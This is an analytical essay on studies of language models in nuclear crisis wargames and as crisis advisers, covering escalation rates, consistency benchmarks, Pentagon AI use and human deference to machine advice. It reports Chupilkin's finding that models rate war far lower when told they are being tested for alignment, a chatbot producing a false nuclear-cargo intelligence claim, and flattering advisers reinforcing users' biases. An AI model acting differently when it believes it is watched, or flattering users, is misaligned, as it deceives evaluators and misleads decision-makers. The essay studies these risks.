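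### Threats that rarely worked

Payne found that the rival de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves for which he could see its next action. For actions at or above a tactical strike, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another, a difference that would amount to a single case. De-escalation followed 77 of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", or 27%, about the same rate as for nuclear-level moves overall. GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats and Claude only 34, but the two models' threats succeeded at nearly the same rate.

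Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. But the 25% rate at which rivals de-escalated after nuclear moves is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often they did so after ordinary moves. If that rate was 40%, nuclear moves made rivals less likely to back down, whereas if it was 10%, nuclear moves worked fairly well. The count also treats a threat as a failure when the rival stayed where it was, even though a threat that stopped a rival from going further deterred it.

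The options included eight ways to concede, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the pre-crisis position, which accounted for about 7% of moves. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation.

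A simpler explanation is the tournament's rules, which made c, the harm from an attack, small in the earlier formula, (p − q)c > v. A nuclear attack reduced a player's military strength, but deaths didn't count towards the result, and a player could win by destroying the other's cities. Conceding meant losing territory, which made up all of v. With c so small compared with v, no threat could make giving in worthwhile. Since no player ever complied, the tournament provides no evidence about q, the chance of attack after compliance, so it can't show whether Gemini's wildness would have made its promises less believable.

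### How much 21 games can show

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. A player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer out of twelve about 19% of the time, so Gemini's poor record could easily be bad luck. GPT-5.2's reversal is less likely to be luck, because if its six wins were distributed at random among its twelve games, all six would fall in the eight deadline games only about 3% of the time.

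The mix of games also affects the ranking. Half of Claude's games against rivals had deadlines, compared with two thirds of GPT-5.2's and Gemini's. If games with and without deadlines count equally, GPT-5.2's win rate falls from 50% to 38% and Gemini's from 33% to 31%, which puts the model that kept its word nearly level with the one that didn't.

The briefing for Beta matters most for what might be learned about ambiguity from these games. Whoever played Beta read that its leader was unpredictable, and whoever played Alpha read an intelligence assessment calling that leader erratic. Gemini repeated the profile's phrase "intuitive with bravado" when describing its own style. GPT-5.2, judging Gemini on turn 3 of one game, cited the "leadership profile" as evidence of erratic behaviour. Some of Gemini's reputation therefore came from the script, but not all of it, because GPT-5.2 also played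 Beta in several games and never described unpredictability as a strategy. Payne makes the same argument, noting that each model's habits persisted whichever side it played.

The accidents also drew criticism. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that they could only make a move more violent. The 46 accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen less violent moves in both cases, yet Payne at one point cites those wars as proof that it was willing to go that far. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The post also complains that the totals for each model include moves selected by the accident rule rather than the model. Payne does say in several places that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's wars, so the problem is more in how he uses the totals than in hiding what happened.

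The accidents might have tested risk beyond control, as in Schelling's rowing boat, but under the rule each accident looked deliberate to the rival. No model told its rival that a move had been unintended, and players took rivals' accidents as evidence of character. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude might now think it unpredictable and called this a "madman" window. Accidents gave players a reputation for recklessness, but they didn't create a shared danger that both sides had reason to end.

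Press coverage centred on the figure of 95%, which the paper uses for two different things. One is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, used it that way. The other is the share in which someone used tactical nuclear weapons, and Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported it as strikes launched. The second count seems to include every move that scored 450 or more. Threats against cities score 850 or 950, so a player that made one without firing anything would count as having used a nuclear weapon. The paper describes three cases in which a player threatened cities before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

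The wording of the prompts may also have encouraged nuclear use. *Shall we play a game?*, a Hacker News thread opened by the user nick238 in 2026, quotes a complaint from someone who had read the game's code, which told the models that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". The line comes from the version of the code that Payne used for the deadline games. If the other version lacked it, the wording could be another reason for GPT-5.2's change. Another commenter pointed out that nobody has run the same scenarios with people, so we can't tell whether the models escalated more than humans would under the same rules.

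The strongest evidence that the rules matter comes from a different game, in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). The researchers, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute and let them describe their moves freely and set their own aims. The crisis ended without war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

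League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and it differed from Payne's in both letting models choose their moves freely and setting no goal, so they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing one feature at a time. Until someone does this, three rival explanations for the models' aggression remain. Payne attributes it to the models and their training, League and Dawson to the goals that a game sets, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, to the texts that models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy deals far more with threats than with ending a war or accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it.

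The models Payne tested are out of date. The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* notes that his version of Claude was already old when he matched it against newer rivals, and the makers have since replaced all three models. The models may also behave differently on another task. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models for a single decision about a defenceless enemy. GPT-5.2, which was restrained in Payne's open-ended games, recommended a nuclear launch in at least 93% of runs, while newer versions of Claude often did not recommend one.

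### From AI players to leaders who take advice

Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear wargames, credit Payne with careful caveats but call it a "category error" to think such tournaments reveal how a nuclear crisis between people would go. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, including what players know from their careers and how they argue with one another, while a game between language models yields data about the models.

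League and Dawson accept this but reply that decision-makers may soon be working with AI, so wargames should study whatever combination decides. On that view, Payne's tournament covers only the AI part of the team. Computer Weekly pointed out that the study did not examine automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine. The models also played leaders rather than advisers whom people could overrule.

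The tournament still shows the risk of following an adviser too closely. If a president did whatever GPT-5.2 recommended in the open-ended games, an adversary could predict his restraint and safely press further. If he followed an adviser like Gemini, he would be hard to predict, but adversaries might doubt his promises as much as his threats. Claude's pattern looks the most useful, since it combined a good reputation with occasional surprise. But it worked over seven or twenty turns against rivals with short memories. Real governments keep records for decades, so if a state went further than it had said it would in one crisis, its adversaries would expect that in the next.

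League and Dawson also think that knowing which AI models an adversary uses, and for which problems, may help a government predict its decisions. They warn researchers that running one model a thousand times won't reveal its bias, because the same bias affects every run. A rival can still use repeated runs to predict the model's advice, since the bias is part of what it wants to predict. But League and Dawson's own AI players went from compromise to nuclear war when one instruction changed, so a rival would need the model's instructions as well as a copy of the model.

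## Tests of whether AI models give predictable crisis advice

A rival can forecast a leader through his AI adviser only if the advice is regular (condition 2) and the rival can work out the regularity from outside (condition 3). The first tests of language models in crisis games suggested that there was little regularity.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight invented nations over 14 turns, with the same model playing all eight. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and the researchers scored each turn by how violent the actions were. They ran the simulation ten times for each of five models. All five escalated early, and in some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the score jumped by more than half in a single turn. The researchers found no reliable pattern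 behind the jumps, but they based this on reading the records and didn't test whether they could forecast the next jump. Because the eight copies react to one another, a small difference on turn 2 can also become a large one by turn 10, which wouldn't happen with an adviser answering a single question.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked models for written advice instead of having them choose from a list of actions. They described a crisis over Taiwan to five models and asked each one 20 times to advise the American president. Software compared the meaning of every pair of answers, scoring identical texts 0 and unrelated texts 1. In ordinary texts, replacing words with synonyms scored about 0.08 and changing the meaning scored about 0.37, so the researchers treated 0.25 or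 more as a difference in substance. All five models scored above 0.25.

The measure probably overstates the differences that would matter to an adversary. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, among the widest differences in the study. The first answer recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated naval defences and non-lethal force against harassment. A rival who wanted to know whether Washington was about to attack would learn the same thing from both.

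A model's advice can be predictable in several ways. The model can give the same answer when someone repeats a question word for word, or when someone rewords it. It can lean the same way across different crises. An outsider who hasn't seen the leader's questions might also be able to forecast which way it leans. A model can have some of these regularities without the others. For example, a model that recommended a blockade in 60% of runs in every crisis would have a very steady leaning, but two runs on the same question would disagree about half the time.

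### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, is by far the largest test of whether models repeat their answers. Eight models answered 9,514 prompts five times each, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, at 72%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the least, at 25%. The researchers shuffled the options on every run, which may explain some of the disagreement, although the order had only a slight effect on the models' choices.

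An adversary could predict a model's advice fairly well even if its five answers to a prompt didn't all match. At least four answers agreed on 67% of the escalation prompts, and at least three agreed on 85% or more. Assuming two agreed on each of the remaining prompts, someone who knew each model's most common answer to each prompt would have matched about 79% of the answers, and slightly fewer on a fresh run. That is close to the 80% assumed in the earlier invented example of a rival with a copy of the adviser, but the rival would need the exact prompt.

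Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps a rival predict its nuclear advice less than it seems to. On 76% of escalation prompts, a model's five answers either all chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, or all chose neither. But the models chose one of these in only 8% to 23% of their answers, so a rival who always guessed "not nuclear" without testing anything would have been right at least 77% of the time. The rival needs to foresee the rare nuclear answers, and for some models these depend heavily on chance. With DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts where another run gave a non-nuclear one. A president who asked such a model once and followed its advice would be leaving the decision largely to chance without knowing it, at odds nobody had chosen.

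Consistent models are not necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in only 1.9% of answers.

### Asking it in other words

A rival who tests a model in advance won't use the same wording as a staff officer in a real crisis. Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether wording affects the answers by setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero and paraphrasing their prompt in 20 ways without changing its meaning. The answers differed less than at the normal temperature, but still more than the researchers expected of texts with the same meaning.

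In Touchent's test, nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent changed only the language, and ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. The table shows how often four of the models recommended a launch when their side was already winning comfortably.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
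|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Opus and GPT-5.2 would be easy to forecast in this test in any language, but Sonnet and Gemini would not. When the two sides were level, Sonnet launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. A rival who tested Sonnet in English would expect a launch, and would usually be wrong if the staff using it worked in Japanese.

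The language in which the model reasoned mattered more than the language of the question. In the situation shown in the table, Touchent told Sonnet to do all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. The same English question with an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%. The question stayed in English, so a clumsy translation doesn't explain the result. The game was unusual, though, because the prompt presented it as an academic exercise, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and let it win by launching without any risk of retaliation. Language might matter less in a crisis where the other side could shoot back.

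Adding one sentence to a prompt can have a similar effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. When the prompt began with a statement that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3. The rating fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

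This might mislead an adversary who probes a model with many similar questions about war. If the model's answers shift because the questions look like a test, the adversary will conclude that the rival's AI adviser is more cautious than it is, and may defy a threat that the rival leader means to carry out. However, Chupilkin used an unusually blunt sentence and leaves it to later work to find out whether subtler hints have the same effect.

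### Leaning the same way across crises

A model's average behavior can be predictable even when its individual answers vary. The benchmark suggests that models do have consistent leanings. GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear option in 23% of its escalation answers and ERNIE 4.5 in 8%, and 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance would explain.

The averages changed when the researchers put different states into identical scenarios. Across all eight models, the share of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The researchers don't call this bias, because real doctrines differ. In a smaller check where models explained themselves at more length, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike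 raised the share of nuclear options for DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and GLM by at most 8 percentage points.

A model's leaning in one kind of decision was a poor predictor of its leaning in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

The models' leanings look even less stable when studies are compared. In the benchmark, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of escalation answers. GPT-5.2 was one of those models, yet it launched in nearly every run of Touchent's game and became far more aggressive under a deadline in *AI Arms and Influence*. The AI players in League and Dawson's wargame changed in a similar way once one side had an explicit goal. The models' recommendations seem to depend on what counts as winning and the consequences of a strike, rather than varying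 at random. A rival who misjudged either factor would draw the wrong conclusion even from sound tests.

### Whether an outsider could forecast the leaning

None of these studies ran the decisive test, which is to predict a model's advice in crises it has not yet faced and then check the predictions. Chupilkin's study comes closest because it shows which factors changed the models' answers. He built 32 scenarios from five factors, each either high or low, and ran every scenario ten times per model. On a scale where 1 is the typical spread of a model's own scores, a high chance of success raised willingness to start the war by 1.14 and strong domestic support raised it by 0.60. High civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81, high military casualties by 0.33 and a high economic cost by 0.29.

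These effects allow a rough estimate of how far an outsider could get with a simple rule. Because each factor was high in exactly half the scenarios, it accounts for a quarter of the square of its effect. Adding up the five gives

(1.14² + 0.60² + 0.81² + 0.33² + 0.29²) / 4 ≈ 0.63.

A single set of weights for all 20 models explains about 63% of the variation in their answers. Weights fitted to one model would explain more. With the added sentence about testing, the shared weights explain only about 38%, partly because success and domestic support lost much of their influence. Civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12 of the 20 models, up from three.

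An adversary who knew how much weight a model ordinarily gives each factor could forecast its advice and also try to influence it. He could try to make a war look hard to win, as deterrence has always involved, but with some idea of how much that would change the advice. He couldn't easily see the other side's estimate of its chances, though, which is the factor with the most weight. A real decision also involves far more than five factors, and most of them aren't simply high or low.

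League and Dawson found a case where AI models are easier to predict but less useful as advisers. In a set of games about the Napoleonic wars, the AI players for France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Anyone who knows the history can predict a model that repeats it. League and Dawson don't know when models switch between repeating history and reasoning, and they propose finding out by starting from real events and changing them step by step. Until someone does that, a rival can't be sure which of the two a model is doing, and the crises that worry governments most are the ones that don't resemble the past.

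### Making the advice steadier

Training a model to follow instructions and avoid harm seems to make it more predictable, though not reliably. Rivera and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 without this training and found it quite unpredictable. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with none for the ordinary GPT-4, and one of its justifications for a launch read, "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison is imperfect because the version without the training also received a shorter history of the game. GPT-3.5, which had been through such training, was still prone to sudden escalations.

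Users can make a model's advice less escalatory and more predictable by changing its settings and instructions. For *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model they expected to be hard to control, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero cut the average escalation score from 6.4 to 3.3 and narrowed the range from about 1 to 12 to about 1 to 5. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about reducing risk before acting had the largest effect, cutting the average to 2.8 and eliminating nuclear actions. Ten runs per version of one small model are weak evidence about the larger models that governments use, but the changes were free and took fewer than 50 words.

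Part of the extra consistency probably comes from the milder scores, since a run with little violence has little room to vary. This is awkward for a leader who relies on threats, because the advice becomes more consistent partly by becoming gentler. That helps him only if the gentler advice is reserved for opponents who comply, and none of these studies reports whether an instruction can achieve that.

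Lowering the temperature also fixes only one of the problems. It makes a model repeat its answer to the same prompt, but Shrivastava and colleagues' paraphrases changed the answers even at a temperature of zero. A rival can't tell whether the leader's staff have added the 50 words, so instructions that make the advice more consistent for the staff can leave outsiders unable to predict it.

### The case against using such games at all

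Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin mainly worries that in an open-ended game the model can play both the actors and the referee. Its output then determines both what a country tries to do and what happens as a result, and a mistake in one can pass unnoticed into the other.

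Matlin lists five ways these games can go wrong. One is "decision laundering", which seems to mean presenting a judgement as though a neutral exercise had produced it. Another is escalation that comes from the referee's rulings instead of the players' choices. The others are opaque refereeing, the collapse of the roles the models are meant to play, and a failure of strategic imagination. Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks can't settle whether a system is safe in this setting, and that the games should be used today to look for faults in models that might influence decisions.

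Others think the models are already useful for exploring options. Elbaum and Panter argue that demands to restrict them are premature, because American officials are adopting them anyway and can use them to run many more simulations than human players could. League and Dawson point out that a researcher can control exactly what background and information an AI player has, and can run hundreds of games in hours. *AI Arms and Influence* describes simulation as a powerful tool, provided researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people.

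Matlin also wants the games played, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They disagree about which results people should use afterwards. A list of moves that the staff hadn't thought of is fairly safe to use, because people can judge each move on its merits. A finding that 70% of runs ended in a ceasefire is much harder to use safely, because a one-sentence change can shift the figure and repeating the runs doesn't remove a model's bias.

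Models may also suggest few new moves. When the benchmark's researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve. This may reflect good options as much as poor imagination, but it gives little support to the hope that models will suggest moves the staff hasn't considered.

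Publishing a safety case could also affect ambiguity, because it would describe the situations in which a system had passed or failed its tests, and foreign intelligence services would want that information. A government could instead let cleared inspectors check the safety case and announce only that they had done so, though this would somewhat reduce public trust.

### What a rival could learn by asking many times

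An intelligence service with the right model could put one version of a crisis to it 400 times and learn the odds of each recommendation for that wording to within about five percentage points. Far fewer runs would be enough for models like GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game. The service could then vary the facts, as Chupilkin did, to learn which ones change the advice most.

Careful use of a model could make its advice even easier for a rival to predict. The benchmark paper recommends repeating runs when testing a model, and a careful staff might do the same when seeking advice, then show the leader only the most common answer. Suppose a model recommends a blockade in 60% of runs and a strike in the rest. A rival who predicts a blockade is right 60% of the time if the staff ask once, but about 85% of the time if they ask 25 times and report the majority answer. Showing the leader the full spread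 of answers would avoid this increase and also show him how uncertain the advice is.

The service would still not have the staff's prompts or know what language they work in. Its copy of the model could also go out of date. Chupilkin warns that companies can change a model without notice, and League and Dawson consider it an open question whether findings about one model apply to others. If they don't, the service has to start testing again each time the model is replaced. A government that keeps its own copy of a model, as League and Dawson suggest for classified games, would control when it is replaced. But if the government used a model that anyone can download, its rivals could keep a copy that never changes.

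When the odds are close to even, a service that had all of this would know the odds but not which answer the leader received. It also could not learn from any number of runs whether he followed that answer.

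## What is known about people who use AI advice in crises

An AI adviser can make a leader easier to predict only if he follows its advice often enough (condition 2) and an adversary can tell that he does (condition 3). Governments don't publish how often their leaders follow such advice, so the evidence comes from officials' descriptions of their systems, experiments on people with much less at stake, and a Soviet computer model of the early 1980s.

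### What armed forces use AI for

Most of the public detail is American. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Maven, the platform used in the Iran war, had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. It combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported that Claude also sifted the data and flagged possible targets for commanders. These reports are evidence that AI made targeting faster, but they don't show whether commanders chose different targets than they would have without it, or whether their choices became more alike.

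Staff also use general chatbots. The Pentagon's portal for them, GenAI.mil, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). None of these officials described a president using AI to decide whether to strike. However, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported an internal Pentagon memo hinting that the military used Anthropic's AI in work on nuclear weapons and missile defence.

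*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A rival trying to forecast the AI's advice therefore has fewer sources to study. But the models keep changing. After a feud between Anthropic's chief executive and the administration, the Pentagon called for the military to remove the company's technology within six months, so any tests a rival had run on Anthropic's Claude would have lost much of their value. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Outsiders may also be learning less than before. In November, experts urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish as much about its work as it used to, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier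 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated across the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, according to the CNN exclusive *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

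*"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) gives the fullest retelling of CNN's story, but it is a newsletter, so its details deserve some caution. In this account, the analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and reached the nuclear conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put it into the standard format for finished intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when someone examined the report and found that the claim was false.

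Commanders could have overruled the machine at any point, but because of the format they may not have known the advice came from a machine. Discussions of automation bias usually assume that people know where the advice comes from.

AI also made the United States less predictable in this incident. Beijing could hardly have foreseen the boarding by studying American interests, or even by questioning a copy of the same chatbot, because it would have lacked the intercepts. But this unpredictability would have given Washington no leverage, because the ship had done nothing that Washington was trying to stop. A boarding would have taught China that it might face force however it behaved. In the earlier formula, that raises q, the chance of attack after compliance.

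### Decisions reserved for people

The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2024 a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not sign (AFP, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Two months later the White House said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to give AI that control (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). Brookings notes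 that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again at the White House in September 2026. Xi called for keeping AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs on the technology (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). But they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

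Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. Only the first version would cover a small strike on a radar station. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

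The pledges by American and Chinese leaders apply to automated launch systems and barely restrict AI decision support. A president who approved whatever an AI adviser recommended would still be "involved" and would still formally make the decision. If both sides keep the pledges, they give up the extra pressure that an automated threat put on British MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey. An adversary learns nothing from the pledges about how a president weighs the advice he receives.

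The rules for advisers are less developed. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to bring AI into nuclear command systems, Futurism reported. In May 2026, four months before CNN's story about the ship, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* suggested that the United States and China discuss how to handle AI errors in a crisis.

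### Experiments on taking advice

The largest experiment on machine advice in a security setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could change it based on a recommendation from a human analyst in some versions and an AI system in others.

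Whether people deferred to AI advice depended partly on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers said the adviser was also mattered. If leaders behave the same way, a rival with a copy of the adviser would have the best chance of predicting the decisions of a president who knew only a little about AI.

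People can defer strongly to AI advice even when it is worthless. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), participants judged whether briefly visible figures were enemies or civilians, then received a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgement in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

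Both experiments used tasks with a right answer, and nobody's career or country depended on the result. A president deciding whether to blockade a port has no correct answer to find, and he faces pressure from aides, allies and voters. These differences could make him rely on AI advice less or more, but neither experiment tested their effect.

Neither study directly measured whether advice made people's choices more alike, but their results allow a rough calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a leader without AI would choose a blockade over a strike 70% of the time. An AI adviser recommends a blockade 60% of the time, independently of the leader's own inclination, and the leader switches in 60% of the cases where they disagree.

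| What the rival knows | Chance of predicting the leader's choice |
|---|---|
| The leader's habits, before he had an adviser | 70% |
| The leader's habits, but not the advice | 64% |
| The advice on this occasion | 82% |

Following advice closely makes this leader easier to predict for a rival who knows the advice, and slightly harder to predict for everyone else. Two leaders who received the same recommendation would also act more alike than they would have without it, although outsiders might not be able to predict what both would do.

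This assumes that the adviser's opinion doesn't depend on the leader's, which may be wrong for chatbots. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' flattery gives people false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases. Such an adviser would reinforce a leader's existing tendencies. A rival would learn more about him from his speeches and past decisions than from testing the model, because a flattering model would tend to agree with the rival's staff too. The same article reports research from Wharton, an American business school, in which people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender".

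### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models that might advise them. Teams of the experts played a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models responded to the same situation separately.

The experts and models often agreed broadly on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Choices also varied between models and depended on whether the model decided directly or first wrote a discussion among imaginary team members. Those discussions were poor, with a "farcical harmony" and hardly any disagreement. The models chose much the same actions even when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

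That last result could matter for the madman strategy. If it also holds when models advise real people, a model would give a volatile leader roughly the advice it would give a cautious one, and leaders who followed it would become more alike. But the experts in this game never saw the models' answers, so the result shows how a model's advice might differ from a human team's, not what a team would do after receiving it. A better test would give a model's recommendations to some teams but not others, then compare how much the choices varied in each group and how long the teams took to decide.

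*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024) describes a Carnegie workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which was a discussion rather than an experiment. The workshop offered technology and regional experts a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and explained their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. Considering this extra advice slowed them down, whereas AI sped up targeting in Iran. Target lists come in a format that staff already know how to approve, but there is no such format for advice on whether to fight over Taiwan.

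### A Soviet computer and the war scare of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began an operation called RYAN, or VRYAN, to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the West. KGB officers abroad watched for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, some officers did not believe the alarming details they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them.

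Soviet officials used a computer model to help judge how much danger their country was in. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in 2015, says the model weighed about 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials felt fairly safe at 60% or more. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%. If it fell below 40%, the KGB and the military were to tell the leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

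In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Historians disagree about this. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles argued that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

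The computer measured a balance of power that was moving against the Soviet Union. It didn't forecast what Ronald Reagan would do. Soviet officials treated a worse balance as a greater danger of attack, and Reagan could have spoken more gently without changing most of the 40,000 factors. To the extent that Soviet leaders relied on the index, they would have expected a growing risk of attack whatever they did, and American ambiguity could only have frightened them further without making them more willing to concede. Western governments had little idea that a falling index was adding to Soviet fears, so the model made Moscow harder for them to understand.

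In September 1983 a different Soviet computer system, used for early warning, reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. RSIS uses the incident to argue that leaders need time to reassess a warning before acting on it. It suggests asking first whether the other side would see the response and whether leaders could reverse it. Petrov had reasons to doubt one implausible alarm, but nobody could dismiss the KGB's index in the same way because it never produced a single claim that an officer could check.

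### Blind spots and groupthink

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) expect AI to strengthen the weaknesses leaders already have. They start from "psychic numbing", in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. In a survey experiment they describe, nearly 3,000 Americans read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American deaths. The strike was preferred to continuing the ground war by 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and by 27.6% when it would kill two million.

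When respondents then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. The casualty figures were accurate throughout, so Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI would not by itself fix the problem. They expect AI to make it worse by delivering warnings and images faster than people can digest them.

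The survey didn't involve AI, so applying its result to AI advice is a prediction. But the result is relevant to any system that recommends options, because whoever or whatever draws up the list can change the choice. To predict a president's choice, a rival who knew his values would also have to know which options his staff had listed together. The rival might learn that if every list came from the same software. Otherwise, the effect makes a president less predictable, even to people who know him well.

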